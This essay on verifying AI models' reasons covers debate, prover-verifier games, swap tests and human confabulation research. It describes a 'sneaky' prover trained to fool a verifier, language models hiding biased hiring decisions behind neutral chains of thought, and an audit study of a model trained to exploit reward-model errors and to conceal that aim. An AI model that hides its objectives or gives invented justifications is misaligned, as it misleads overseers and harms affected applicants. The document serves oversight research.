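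The prover must also be able to answer every subclaim it uses. A prover whose only argument for a true conclusion is unstable loses, so the method rejects some true conclusions to avoid accepting false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use this kind of debate only for questions settled by many pieces of uncertain evidence.

The estimator also needs more computing power than the prover, and each extra subclaim per round multiplies the theoretical limit on its work by about eight. The guarantee concerns the average reward, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular question. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem by redefining stability. The theorem still concerns idealized debaters and does not show that language models trained this way would find the strategies it describes.

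### Prover–verifier games

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained the judge as well as the model in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They first rewarded a model only for correct answers to school mathematics problems. It became very accurate, but its written solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. People given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them. Rewarding a model only for correct answers can therefore make its justifications worse, even if it is never rewarded for misleading anyone.

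They then trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. They trained the larger model, the prover, in two roles. In the helpful role, it was rewarded most for correct solutions that the verifier rated as likely to be correct. In the sneaky role, it was rewarded most for incorrect solutions that the verifier rated that way. In each round they trained a new verifier on solutions that included those from earlier rounds, so it learned from the incorrect solutions that earlier verifiers had rated as correct.

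As the rounds went on, the sneaky prover needed more training to fool the verifier, and its mistakes became subtler. People judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately, which is encouraging because nobody had trained the prover on human judgments. But the helpful prover never became as accurate as the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax.

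The verifier was about a thousandth the size of the prover. Training became unstable with a verifier a tenth that size, and a verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool. The method also needs problems with known answers. The researchers attacked their verifiers in several ways but couldn't test every possible deception, so an overseer doesn't get the guarantee that a sound checker provides.

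Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility from explanation, so a legible solution is in effect an independent justification. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) builds this separation into training by using two models. The solver learns only to be correct, and the translator turns its solution into a form that a weaker model can check. The experiments reportedly showed no legibility tax. The translation is openly a justification written after the fact, but the translator still needs a solution to work from.

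### Rewarding each written step

Developers can also have a judge score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Kirchner and colleagues mention that Lightman and colleagues (2024) trained models in mathematics this way, using expensive human supervision.

Suppose a shop has three boxes of 12 eggs and six eggs break. A model writes that 3 × 12 = 38 and that 38 − 6 = 30. The answer, 30, is correct because the two mistakes cancel. A reward based only on the final answer would reinforce both mistakes, while a judge who scored each step would penalize them.

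A model trained on such scores should write better arguments, but the scores don't show that the argument produced the answer. Another model might recognize 30 from similar problems and then write 3 × 12 = 36 and 36 − 6 = 30 to go with it. The judge sees the same text as from a model that calculated the answer, so both get the same reward. This hardly matters for the eggs, because the steps prove the answer, but it matters for the unsigned letter, because the village and the turn of phrase don't prove who wrote it. The archivist could approve both steps even though the network was responding to the editor's punctuation, and she would then trust its judgment on unedited letters too much.

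The judge can also make mistakes about individual steps, and the reward depends on how the step scores are combined. When Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate small portions of the sneaky prover's solutions, the average rating rose over the rounds while the lowest stayed very low. A reward based on the average would therefore have favoured solutions with one well-hidden mistake, while a reward based on the lowest rating would have penalised many of them.

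### Conclusions with no steps to state

All these designs reward arguments, so they can work against a model whose intuition is more accurate than the arguments it can state. Suppose the model's intuition about style identifies the right author of a letter 90 per cent of the time, but the evidence it can put into words favours the right author only 70 per cent of the time. If the judge follows the stated evidence, the model gets the most reward by naming whoever that evidence favours. Training would then lower its accuracy from 90 to 70 per cent while making its answers easier to defend.

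Barnes and Christiano recognized this limit. They think experts are justified in being 90 per cent confident far more often than they could prove it to a layperson step by step, because experts rely on concepts they trust from experience. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds that the version of a computation that people can check may be far too long for an AI to write out, even when the AI's own version is short.

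The prover–verifier game would do a little better, since its rewards depend on known answers as well as on persuasion. But the helpful prover would still have to convince the verifier, and the translator would have no reasoning to translate. If the verifier learned to recognize the novelist's style, the archivist would have a second intuition to trust but still no argument to check. Step-by-step reward is the least suited to such cases, because a model with no steps to report can earn it only by making some up. Those steps may be sound even though they had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

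Prover–estimator debate fits some intuitions surprisingly well. If the model could list 200 small habits of style, most of them pointing to the novelist, its argument would be stable, because a few mistaken clues wouldn't change the result. The debate can therefore handle many clues, as long as the model can state each one and the archivist can judge the one that the debate ends on. But a network may respond to combinations of features that nobody has words for.

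For decisions like these, Barnes and Christiano think people need grounds for trusting what a model has learned from its data, rather than a debate about each answer. Debaters could still help the archivist assess those grounds. One could cite the model's track record, and the other could object that editors had prepared all the trial letters but not hers. She could check that objection in an afternoon, and neither debater would have to explain the novelist's style.

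## Hidden motives behind choices that can each be defended

Even a faultless argument for an option may leave out why the model chose it. Many decisions, unlike the question of who wrote the unsigned letter, have more than one acceptable answer. Suppose the archivist lets the model order the archive's storage boxes. For each order, the model compares two products, picks one and writes a sentence defending its choice. The products are nearly equal overall, but one is slightly cheaper and the other slightly sturdier, so the model can truthfully defend either choice by citing price or sturdiness.

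That sentence gives a normative reason, because it shows that the chosen box is acceptable. It doesn't give the motivating reason for choosing that box over the other, since the model could have written an equally good sentence for either. If some of the boxes came from a company that owns part of the model's developer, the model could favour this company in every order without ever choosing a bad box. The archivist would find nothing wrong, however carefully she checked each defence.

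If no acceptable box costs over 2 per cent more than another, the favouritism can't raise the archive's bill by more than 2 per cent. Rival suppliers could lose far more, though, and when the model is choosing between job applicants, rejected applicants can't see its other decisions.

### Experiments on people with an excuse

Psychologists have studied such motives by varying whether people have an excuse for acting on them. Melvin Snyder, Robert Kleck and colleagues (1979) asked people to choose between two places to watch a film, each with someone already sitting there. One of the two people seated appeared to be disabled. When both screens showed the same film, people tended to sit with the disabled person. When the films differed, most sat with the other person, a choice they could explain as a preference for the film.

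A single choice of this kind reveals very little. Suppose a woman wants to avoid the disabled person but will do so only when she has an excuse, and that a preference for either film, A or B, counts as one. She would then make four choices:

- film A with the disabled person over film A with the other person
- film A with the other person over film B with the disabled person
- film B with the disabled person over film B with the other person
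- film B with the other person over film A with the disabled person

Each choice makes sense alone, but together they form a cycle, so no fixed ranking of the four options could produce them. An observer who saw all four choices would know that something besides her taste in films influenced them.

Identifying the hidden motive is harder. *Choosing for the Right Reasons* (2023) shows that under one earlier economic model of such behaviour, an analyst could conclude only that the person prefers one film to the other. The choices would even fit someone who prefers to sit with the disabled person when all else is equal. The paper proposes a narrower model, in which a person has one true preference and a set of preferences she could use as justifications, which lets an analyst infer more about what she wants.

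Hsee (1996), in *Elastic Justification*, distinguished justifiable factors, which a judge thinks he should consider, from unjustifiable ones, which he wants to consider but knows he shouldn't. Hsee proposed that unjustifiable factors have more influence when the justifiable ones are elastic, meaning that the judge can reasonably read them in more than one way. For example, a manager who wants to hire a friend can't justify the choice with a typing test on which the friend scored 62 and a rival 70. But if he knows only that the friend scored between 60 and 75, he can honestly say that the friend's score might be higher than the rival's.

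But the degree of vagueness also limits what people will do. In four experiments on how people pass on uncertain information, *Stretching the Truth* found that they kept their reports within the range their uncertainty allowed, rather than saying whatever suited them. So an overseer who can't remove a motive may still be able to reduce its effect by making the criteria more exact.

People can also change how much weight they give each criterion. Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004), in *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*, report six studies of this in hiring and college admissions. In one, participants chose a manager for a construction company. One leading candidate had more education and the other had more experience. When the candidates' names didn't reveal their sex, 76 per cent of participants preferred the one with more education. When that candidate was a man and the other a woman,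 the figure was 75 per cent. When the woman had more education, 43 per cent preferred her, and participants gave education less importance when they explained their decisions.

Valuing experience over education is a good reason for hiring someone, so no participant's explanation was visibly wrong. The bias can also run in an unexpected direction. *The Judgment Bias Task* describes the admissions studies, in which participants chose between a Black and a white applicant with different strengths and favoured the Black applicant whichever strengths the researchers had given him. Each person made only one choice, so the results show that the group as a whole was biased, but not which participants were.

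In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked people to choose a police chief. Some saw a man with a good formal education and a woman with experience on the streets, and others saw the reverse. People tended to decide that the job needed whichever qualifications the man had. The discrimination disappeared when they had to say which qualifications mattered before they learned the candidates' sex. The archivist could likewise have the model set the weights for price and sturdiness before giving it any products to compare. This would work only if the model didn't already have information about which weights favoured the company.

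Norton, Sommers and colleagues (2006) found in *Mixed Motives and Racial Bias* that people formed justifications while they were evaluating the candidates, not only after choosing. If a model's reasoning develops in a similar way, its chain of thought could be biased from the start, and the archivist would learn little from knowing that the model wrote its reasons before its answer.

Warning people against bias may not help much. *Age-Based Hiring Discrimination as a Function of Equity Norms and Self-Perceived Objectivity* found in an experiment that a statement forbidding discrimination led people to say they had relied more on applicants' expertise and less on their age, but they could not adequately correct for the bias itself.

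### How courts look for pretext

American courts have to detect hidden motives when lawyers choose a jury. A peremptory challenge lets a lawyer remove a prospective juror without giving a reason, and in *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986) the Supreme Court set out a test for whether a prosecutor had used one because of race. ABA Journal's *Challenging Peremptories* describes the test's three steps. The defendant presents initial evidence of a racial motive, the prosecutor offers a racially neutral explanation, and the judge decides whether that explanation is a pretext.

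A neutral explanation is easy to give. Morrison, in *Negotiating peremptory challenges*, notes that it doesn't have to be "persuasive, or even plausible", although the judge may still disbelieve it at the last step. She describes an experiment by Samuel Sommers and Michael Norton in which students and lawyers played a prosecutor with one challenge left. They had to remove either a journalist who had written about police misconduct or a person who distrusted statistics, which mattered because the case relied on DNA evidence. One of the two was Black and the other white, and the experimenters varied which one was Black.

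Participants removed the journalist 77 per cent of the time when he was Black and 53 per cent when he was white. Yet 96 per cent said their most important reason was the journalist's knowledge of misconduct or the other person's distrust of statistics, both of which are sensible worries for a prosecutor.

We can see from these figures why a judge has difficulty ruling on a single challenge. Suppose nobody was less likely to remove a candidate because he was Black. Then, of every 77 people who removed the Black journalist, 53 would have removed him anyway and 24 did so because he was Black. The probability that race decided any one of these challenges is about 31 per cent. A judge who had to say what probably happened in each case would have to clear all 77, even though 24 of them had discriminated.

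For this reason, Sommers (2007) argues in *On Race, Judgment, and Ideology* that data from many judgments are the most useful for identifying bias, while the law usually focuses on the one decision in dispute. He also thinks that denials of racism provide little information, because people make them, often sincerely, whether or not they were biased.

In *Miller-El v. Dretke* (2005), the Supreme Court used prosecutors' other decisions as evidence about the disputed ones. Prosecutors in Dallas had removed 10 of the 11 eligible Black candidates from the jury in a murder trial. One was Billy Jean Fields, who supported the death penalty. The prosecutor said he had removed Fields because Fields believed it was wrong to execute anyone who could be rehabilitated. Fields had not said this, and the prosecutors had accepted white jurors who also thought that criminals could reform. When the defence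 pointed out the mistake, the prosecutor gave another reason, that Fields's brother had a criminal record.

The Court held that if a prosecutor's reason for removing a Black prospective juror applies just as well to a similar white person who was allowed to serve, this is evidence of discrimination. The two people don't have to match exactly, since hardly any two would. The Court also refused to consider a better reason that the prosecutor hadn't given. It had done the same in *Chenery* to leave the choice to the responsible agency, but here it was trying to find out why the prosecutor acted, and a reason a judge thinks of years later isn't evidence of that.

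The comparison works best when the stated reason is specific. If a prosecutor says that a candidate seemed "sullen", it is hard to check whether the jurors he kept were just as sullen. Justice Thurgood Marshall warned in *Batson* that a prosecutor's racism might lead him to see a Black candidate this way, and that a judge's racism might lead the judge to agree.

In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the stated reason for a decision that was otherwise lawful. The Secretary of Commerce, Wilbur Ross, wanted to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census, and said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The Court found that the law allowed him to ask, and that the evidence before him could support his choice. But the record showed that he had been determined to add the question long before the Justice Department requested it,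 and that his staff had looked for a department willing to make the request. The Court concluded that the stated reason seemed contrived and sent the matter back. The government then dropped the question.

The Court didn't have to establish Ross's real motive in order to find that his stated reason didn't explain his decision. But it relied on internal documents about how he reached that decision, and a model may leave no comparable record.

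### Counting across many decisions

The archivist can still count how often the model picks the company's boxes. Suppose the model has placed 200 orders, each a choice between one of the company's boxes and a nearly equal rival, and it picked the company's box 120 times. If the model were indifferent, each choice would be like a fair coin toss. The probability of exactly k picks would be the number of ways to choose k orders from 200, divided by 2²⁰⁰. Adding this up for every split at least as uneven as 120 to 80, in either direction, gives about 0.006. An indifferent model would rarely produce such a split, even though the archivist could defend each of the 200 choices.

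She needs many decisions. A 12 to 8 split in 20 orders has the same proportions, but an indifferent model would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time. With 200 orders, she has roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting a model that favours the company 60 per cent of the time, at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. She would need nearly 5,000 orders to have the same chance of detecting a model that favours the company 52 per cent of the time.

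The calculation also assumes that the orders are independent. If there were only ten pairs of products, each ordered 20 times, and the model always made the same choice from a given pair, she would have just ten independent decisions, split six to four. A fair coin produces a split at least that uneven about three quarters of the time. The calculation further assumes that she suspected this company before she looked at the orders. If she had tested 20 companies instead, the chance of at least one false alarm would rise to about 11 per cent.

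Even a sound result does not show which orders favouritism affected. A model without the preference would have picked the company about 100 times, so about 20 of the company's 120 orders resulted from the preference. The probability that any particular one did is about one in six. The archivist could reasonably stop using the model for these orders, but a rival supplier couldn't show that it had probably lost a particular order unfairly.

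The split also doesn't prove that the model prefers the company for its own sake. The company might deliver a day sooner, and the model might have noticed this when the archivist didn't.

### What happens when only one factor changes

She can separate these explanations with a swap test, which changes only the suspected factor. She runs the 200 comparisons again with the makers' names exchanged, so that each of the company's boxes carries a rival's name and each rival's box carries the company's. If the model was responding to the name, it will again pick the box with the company's name about 120 times. If it was responding to the boxes, it will pick the same boxes as before, and only about 80 of them will now carry the company's name.

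The result may fall in between. Suppose the name effect adds n picks and the product effect adds p. The first run gives 100 + n + p = 120, and the second gives 100 + n − p. If the second total is 110, n is 15 and p is 5, so the name accounts for most of the preference. Models choose their words partly at random, so some choices will change between runs, and she should repeat both runs before relying on a small difference.

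Researchers have long tested employers in the same way. *Implicit Bias in the Courtroom* (2012) reviews studies that sent out applications identical except for a trait such as race or sex. Typically, employers treated the disadvantaged group worse in 20 to 40 per cent of cases, after subtracting the cases where they treated it better. In the best-known of these studies, firms called back applicants named "Emily" more often than those named "Lakisha". The experimenters did not have to ask employers for their reasons or assess those reasons.

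A swap test can miss a motive that affects only rare, important orders. If the model favours the company in only one order out of 1,000, such as a contract for a new building, a random sample of 200 orders has an 82 per cent chance of containing no such case. The archivist could invent large contracts for the test, but the model might respond differently to them.

The test may also remove the conditions in which the bias appears. Sommers found that white mock jurors judged Black and white defendants similarly in racially charged cases, such as an assault in a basketball team with a history of racial hostility, but were harsher on Black defendants in ordinary cases. He had expected the most bias in the charged cases, and his explanation is that an obvious racial issue reminds people to be careful. An auditor who tests a model only on cases that are plainly about fairness could miss bias in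 the same way.

Swapping a factor to see whether a decision changes only works for factors the tester has thought of. *Implicit Bias in the Courtroom* describes a study of 216 prisoners in Florida in which Black and white offenders received similar sentences for similar crimes. A test for race alone would have missed that, within each group, people with more stereotypically African features received longer sentences. Prisoners one standard deviation above the average for these features received sentences seven to eight months longer than those one standard deviation below it.

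When factors go together, a test can miss a bias or suggest one that isn't there. If the archivist changes the company's name but leaves its address on the product sheet, the model can still recognize the company, and the test may miss the preference. If the company is known for honouring its guarantees, the model may have a good reason to respond to the name, but the test will make it look biased. To control for this, she could add a sentence to both product sheets saying that the makers honour their guarantees equally well. She would need to do the same for every other legitimate reason she could think of.

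### Job applicants screened by language models

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) ran swap tests on models that screened job applicants. They used real résumés from information technology and changed only the names, to suggest a different race or sex. Every prompt also included one of four versions of an instruction not to discriminate.

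With a simple prompt, the models showed very little bias. The researchers then added details that a real employer might supply, such as a company's name, its location, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only candidates in the top 10 per cent. With these details, interview rates for otherwise identical applicants differed by up to 12 per cent. The bias appeared in models from several developers, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Whenever it appeared, it favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. An auditor thinking of "Emily" and "Lakisha" might expect the opposite.

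Some of the models wrote a short chain of thought before deciding. It showed no sign of the bias, and the models justified their decisions on neutral grounds, much as the participants who played a prosecutor did. An employer who read the reasoning for a single rejected applicant would probably have found nothing wrong with it.

Removing names wasn't enough to prevent the bias. Karvonen and Marks took anonymous résumés and added membership of an alumni group from either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a predominantly white one in the same city (Georgetown or Emory). This could also bias the models. But a college can suggest prestige and academic focus as well as race, so an employer could claim that the model was responding to something legitimate.

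To test that, Karvonen and Marks made the swap inside the network. A model represents the résumé it is processing as long lists of numbers called activations. They used a separate set of invented examples to find a direction in these numbers that distinguished text about Black people from text about white people. They then set each résumé's position along that direction to the midpoint between the two groups and left the rest unchanged. This greatly reduced the effect of the colleges, which is fairly good evidence that race was involved. It isn't conclusive, because the direction might also capture other things that the model associates with race.

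In every test, the same method kept the bias below 2.5 per cent, but it needs access to the network's activations, which employers using commercial models normally don't have. Developers have since replaced the commercial models in the study, so the figures may not apply to current ones. The gap between the simple and the realistic prompts is probably the more lasting lesson, because the simple prompts resembled the tests that led earlier researchers to conclude that a warning was enough.

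Karvonen and Marks chose the factors they tested. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues had language models suggest them. Their system reads a set of applications, proposes features that might affect a model's decisions, writes versions with and without each feature, and tests whether the decisions change. It corrects for the number of features tested, and reports only those that affect the decisions but that the model doesn't cite in its reasoning. On hiring, loans and university admissions, it found known biases such as race and sex, along with some that nobody had been looking for, including fluency in Spanish and the formality of the applicant's writing.

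This makes it less likely that an auditor will overlook a factor, but the system can still find only features that a model suggests. Some of these features may be legitimate influences. Formal writing, for example, is relevant to some jobs, so a person has to decide whether its influence is a fault. Leaving out a minor influence is not always concealment either, since nobody expects a short explanation to mention everything.

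### Audits of a model with a planted objective

A biased screening model may respond to race without pursuing any further aim. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could discover an aim behind many different habits. They trained a model to do whatever it believed the reward models used in training would score highly, even if users wouldn't want it.

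The researchers taught the model this by giving it invented documents about 52 supposed errors in reward models, one of which was scoring recipes higher if they included chocolate. They rewarded the model for exploiting some of the errors, and it also began to exploit others. They also trained it not to reveal its aim when asked.

Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with the model, without being told its objective. The three that succeeded could study the network itself and search its training data, where they found the documents about reward models. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find the objective.

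A recipe with chocolate can be good, and someone who read a few hundred of the model's recipes might notice that too many included it. But they would have found only one of the model's habits. To connect it with the others, the successful teams needed evidence about how the model acquired these habits, much as the Supreme Court needed the Commerce Department's documents.

The experiment used only one model and four teams, too few to estimate how often such audits succeed. The teams also knew there was something to find. When auditors examine an ordinary commercial model and find nothing, they can't tell whether it has no hidden objective or they have missed one. The archivist has similar access to the fourth team's, but she also has the 200 orders and can rerun them with the names swapped.

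## What experiments show about people's accounts of their own reasons

The researchers who planted an objective in a model also trained it to hide that objective, but a person can give a false account of her reasons without hiding anything. The people who removed the Black journalist from the jury, for example, may have sincerely believed they were worried only about what he knew of police misconduct. Psychologists call a sincere but false account of one's own reasons or experience a *confabulation*. People usually accept each other's word about why they did something, and psychologists have spent about fifty years testing how far that trust is justified.

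### Causes that people did not report

The best-known evidence comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, 52 passers-by compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned its position when explaining the choice. When the interviewer asked whether position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

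In another study, 81 students memorized pairs of words and later named the first detergent that came to mind. Learning the pair "ocean–moon" made them more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such tests, the pairs raised the share of answers they were meant to prompt from 10 to 20 per cent. The students could still recall nearly all the pairs, yet they almost never gave the pairs as a reason for their answers. Those who named Tide said that it was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

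Some of these explanations may have been true. If 10 per cent of students would have given the target answer anyway, the word pairs account for only about half of the target answers. Even a student influenced by the pair might not have thought of Tide if his mother had used another brand. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that their subjects may often have been right to say that something else mattered more. The comparison shows that the students as a group left out a real cause, but not which of them gave a false account.

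People also reported causes that had no effect. Students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken woman accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without the description of the baby's messy crib, and they found the passage just as moving. But 86 per cent of those who had read the description said it had increased the passage's impact.

Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, who asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart for anyone to hold both. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. They typically tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. Maier had also shown some of them a weight twirling on a cord, a hint he knew to be useless. Those who saw the twirling weight before the swinging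 cord all said that the weight had helped them and that the swinging cord hadn't. These mistakes cast no doubt on the solution, since anyone could see that the cords were tied.

### Where the explanations come from

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their own responses by judging what would plausibly cause them, much as an outsider would. Someone who says she enjoyed a party because she liked the guests may simply be applying the theory that people enjoy parties when they like the guests.

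Nisbett tested this with Nancy Bellows. Women read a file about an applicant for a counselling job, and the experimenters varied five factors, including whether she was attractive, had an excellent academic record or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant and said how each factor had affected their ratings. Observers who hadn't seen the file predicted how each factor would affect such ratings. In the table, a correlation of 1 means two sets of figures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

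| Judgment about the applicant | Women's reports compared with the true effects | Women's reports compared with observers' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Both the women and the observers were accurate about intelligence, where everyone knows that academic records should count. On the other judgments, the women's reports had almost no correlation with the true effects, though they still resembled the observers' guesses. Each correlation is based on only five factors, so a mistake about one could change it a great deal.

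Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations where they expected people to be wrong. They add that this hardly helped, because their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than their subjects' reports. They also accept that people might do better if an experimenter interrupted them in the middle of a decision or coached them to observe their own thoughts.

### Explaining an action from the other half of the brain

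In the stockings study, nobody can be sure what a particular shopper knew about her own choice. In *The Integrated Mind* (1978), Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described a patient whose knowledge of his own choices they could control more closely. Surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of his brain to treat his epilepsy. Each half received images from the opposite side of his view, and the left half controlled his speech.

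The experimenters showed a chicken's claw to the left half of his brain and a snowy scene to the right half, then asked him to point to pictures that matched what he had seen. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel. When they asked why, he answered using the left half of his brain, which hadn't seen the snow. He said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

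The patient readily gave a false cause for the action. This shows that a person can explain an action without the relevant information and not notice that anything is missing. But few people have had this surgery, and it cut off information that other people's explanations may draw on, so the case can't establish how often people with intact brains confabulate.

### Defending a choice one did not make

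Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, devised a way to detect when individual people with intact brains gave reasons that couldn't be true. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed the participant the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the 15 trials, he used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

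Participants noticed the switch at once in 13 per cent of these trials, and in at most 26 per cent when everyone who later said they had noticed is counted. In the rest, they typically explained why they preferred a face they had rejected. Some mentioned a feature that only the substituted face had, which can't have been a reason for the original choice. Others described the face they had chosen, for example praising the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph they were holding. Many comments were too general to fit one face better than the other.

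Johansson and colleagues call this *choice blindness*. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) later reported it in shoppers choosing between two jams or two teas. The shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

The method also works to some extent on opinions. In a 2012 study by Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg, people filled in a survey of moral opinions, and a trick with the paper reversed two of the statements they had rated. When asked to explain their answers, 69 per cent failed to notice at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had just said. In a study published the next year, the team altered Swedish voters' answers on political issues before an election. The voters corrected no more than 22 per cent of the altered answers.

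People in these experiments defended choices they hadn't made, but that doesn't show that their explanations of their real choices are false. Johansson and colleagues raise that suspicion because the two kinds of explanation were equally detailed, emotional and confident. But a true explanation can sound like a false one, just as an honest witness can sound like a good liar.

Jonathan Haidt's work on *moral dumbfounding* shows people failing to find reasons for their judgments. Around 2000, he and his colleagues asked students about a brother and sister who secretly sleep together once, use contraception and come to no harm. The interviewer rebutted each objection, and many students kept saying it was wrong while honestly admitting that they couldn't explain why. In 2015, Edward Royzman and colleagues found that many people don't believe the story's assurance that nobody would be harmed,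 so they do have a reason, even though the interviewer has ruled it out.

### Whether people noticed the swaps

Participants might notice a swap and say nothing, out of politeness or indifference. Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that interviews afterwards had ruled out fear of speaking up as the explanation. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, checked whether people noticed swaps by measuring their pupils, which widen when they are surprised. The 64 participants chose between pictures on a screen, and in eight of 30 trials the computer then displayed the picture they had rejected. Participants' pupils widened after the swaps whether or not they reported them. Some also identified swaps afterwards that they hadn't mentioned at the time.

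The evidence that people detect swaps without reporting them seems less conclusive than Grassi and colleagues claim, because people's pupils might react to an unexpected picture even if they don't realize what was wrong. Participants also identified the swaps only after the experimenters had told them about the trick, so some may have worked out which picture they would have chosen. But anyone who did notice a swap and made up a reason anyway wasn't confabulating, because the explanation wasn't sincere.

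In three experiments, *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* found that people reported swaps more often when the experimenter seemed less reliable. People may doubt their own memory more when the experimenter seems competent, or they may be more reluctant to contradict the experimenter.

Rates also vary widely between studies. In the face experiments in *This is the person you selected* (Sauerland, 2014), people who had made evaluative choices failed to notice only 27 per cent of swaps at the time. When they had to recognize a face, they missed about a third of swaps if they saw the wrong face straight away and 68 per cent if they saw it 48 hours later. Choice blindness is therefore a real effect, but its frequency can't be given as a single figure.

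### What a self-report has to be about

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, argue that many famous studies asked people the wrong question. They say researchers should ask soon after the decision, give people good cues for remembering it, prevent irrelevant pressures from influencing the answers, and ask about information that affected the decision.

Newell and Shanks think the stockings study fails the last of these tests. Suppose a shopper looks at the pairs from left to right and prefers each new pair if it seems no worse than the one before. If the pairs are identical, she will choose the one on the far right. She can truthfully say that she was comparing quality and that position didn't matter to her. On this account, position affected her choice only by setting the order in which she looked. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views an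 apartment each day from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced his choice.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related objection that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself. A shopper might know how she compared the stockings without knowing why that comparison led her to choose one pair.

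This is a good defence of the shopper's self-knowledge, but it remains a conjecture because Nisbett and Wilson didn't ask whether she had used such a rule. It helps less if someone wants to correct her choice. A shop manager who relied on her account would still think the pair on the right was better made, and he would have to rearrange the stockings to discover her mistake.

Newell and Shanks also cite later studies in which people predicted their own responses better than observers did, which contradicts the claim that people have no privileged information. They conclude more broadly that there is little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decisions, but this is more disputed. Sher and Winkielman (2014) accept the criticism of how researchers measure awareness but think Newell and Shanks understate the remaining evidence. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014) agree that nobody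 has established a significant role for an intelligent unconscious, but warn against concluding that unconscious influences don't exist.

### The weights people say they use

Researchers can test self-reports more directly when someone makes many similar judgments. They fit a linear formula to her past judgments, much as LIME does to a model's outputs, to infer how much weight she gave each piece of information. They then compare these weights with the ones she says she used.

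The reasons people give for their judgments often differ from the factors that influenced those judgments. Newell and Shanks describe a 1972 study of 13 stockbrokers in which the weights the brokers said they gave to different factors had a correlation of only 0.34 with the weights inferred from their judgments. People tend to overstate how much they rely on minor factors and understate how much they rely on major ones.

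The method may explain part of the difference between how important people say each factor is to them and the weight a formula infers from their judgments. In real patients, obesity and high blood pressure often go together, so a doctor may look at whichever is easier to see. Researchers usually invent patients in whom the two are unrelated, because this makes each factor's weight easier to estimate. If the doctor still switches between them, the formula gives each a moderate weight, even though she truthfully says that both are very important to her.

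People do better when they only have to recognize their own weights. In another study, doctors decided whether to prescribe drugs for 130 imaginary patients. Ten months later, each doctor saw 12 charts of inferred weights, including their own, and picked the three that looked most like their own policy. Their picks included their own chart 48 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent by chance, which shows some self-knowledge.

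People also seem to report their reasons more accurately when asked right after each judgment. David Lagnado and colleagues (2006) asked people learning a prediction task to rate, after every prediction, how much they had relied on each clue. These ratings agreed closely with the weights inferred from their predictions. Researchers have also interviewed flight instructors in detail about how they made their judgments. For 12 of 19 instructors, the policy they described predicted their judgments better than the fitted formula did.

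Other evidence suggests that people leave something out when they explain their judgments. Two studies found that people were good at recognizing the weights they gave to different factors. Yet in nearly every case, the weights inferred from their earlier judgments predicted new judgments better than the weights they stated.

### Guided recall

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, tried to improve people's accounts by interviewing them differently. They repeated the experiment with faces, but in one of the three swapped trials the experimenter handed back the photograph face down. An interviewer then helped the participant relive the moment of choosing, asking what she had seen, heard and felt, and steered her away from general explanations. Participants detected 80 per cent of the swaps after such an interview, but without one they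 detected about as few as in the original study.

Participants' detection of the swap after the interview shows that they had kept more information about the choice than their first answers suggested. But someone can detect a swap by remembering which face she chose, even if she is wrong about why she chose it. The interview also made participants think about their choice before they looked at the substituted face, which may have strengthened their memory of the original. Researchers could test whether such interviews also reveal causes by using them in an experiment like the one with the stockings, where they know that position affected people's choices.

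### Reasons as a way of persuading others

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber offer an explanation for why people give reasons fluently but misreport the causes of their judgments. In a 2011 paper and in *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), they argue that human reasoning evolved mainly for use with other people. People produce reasons to justify themselves and persuade others, and they assess other people's reasons to decide whom to believe. To justify herself or persuade others, a person needs good arguments more than an accurate history of her own thinking.

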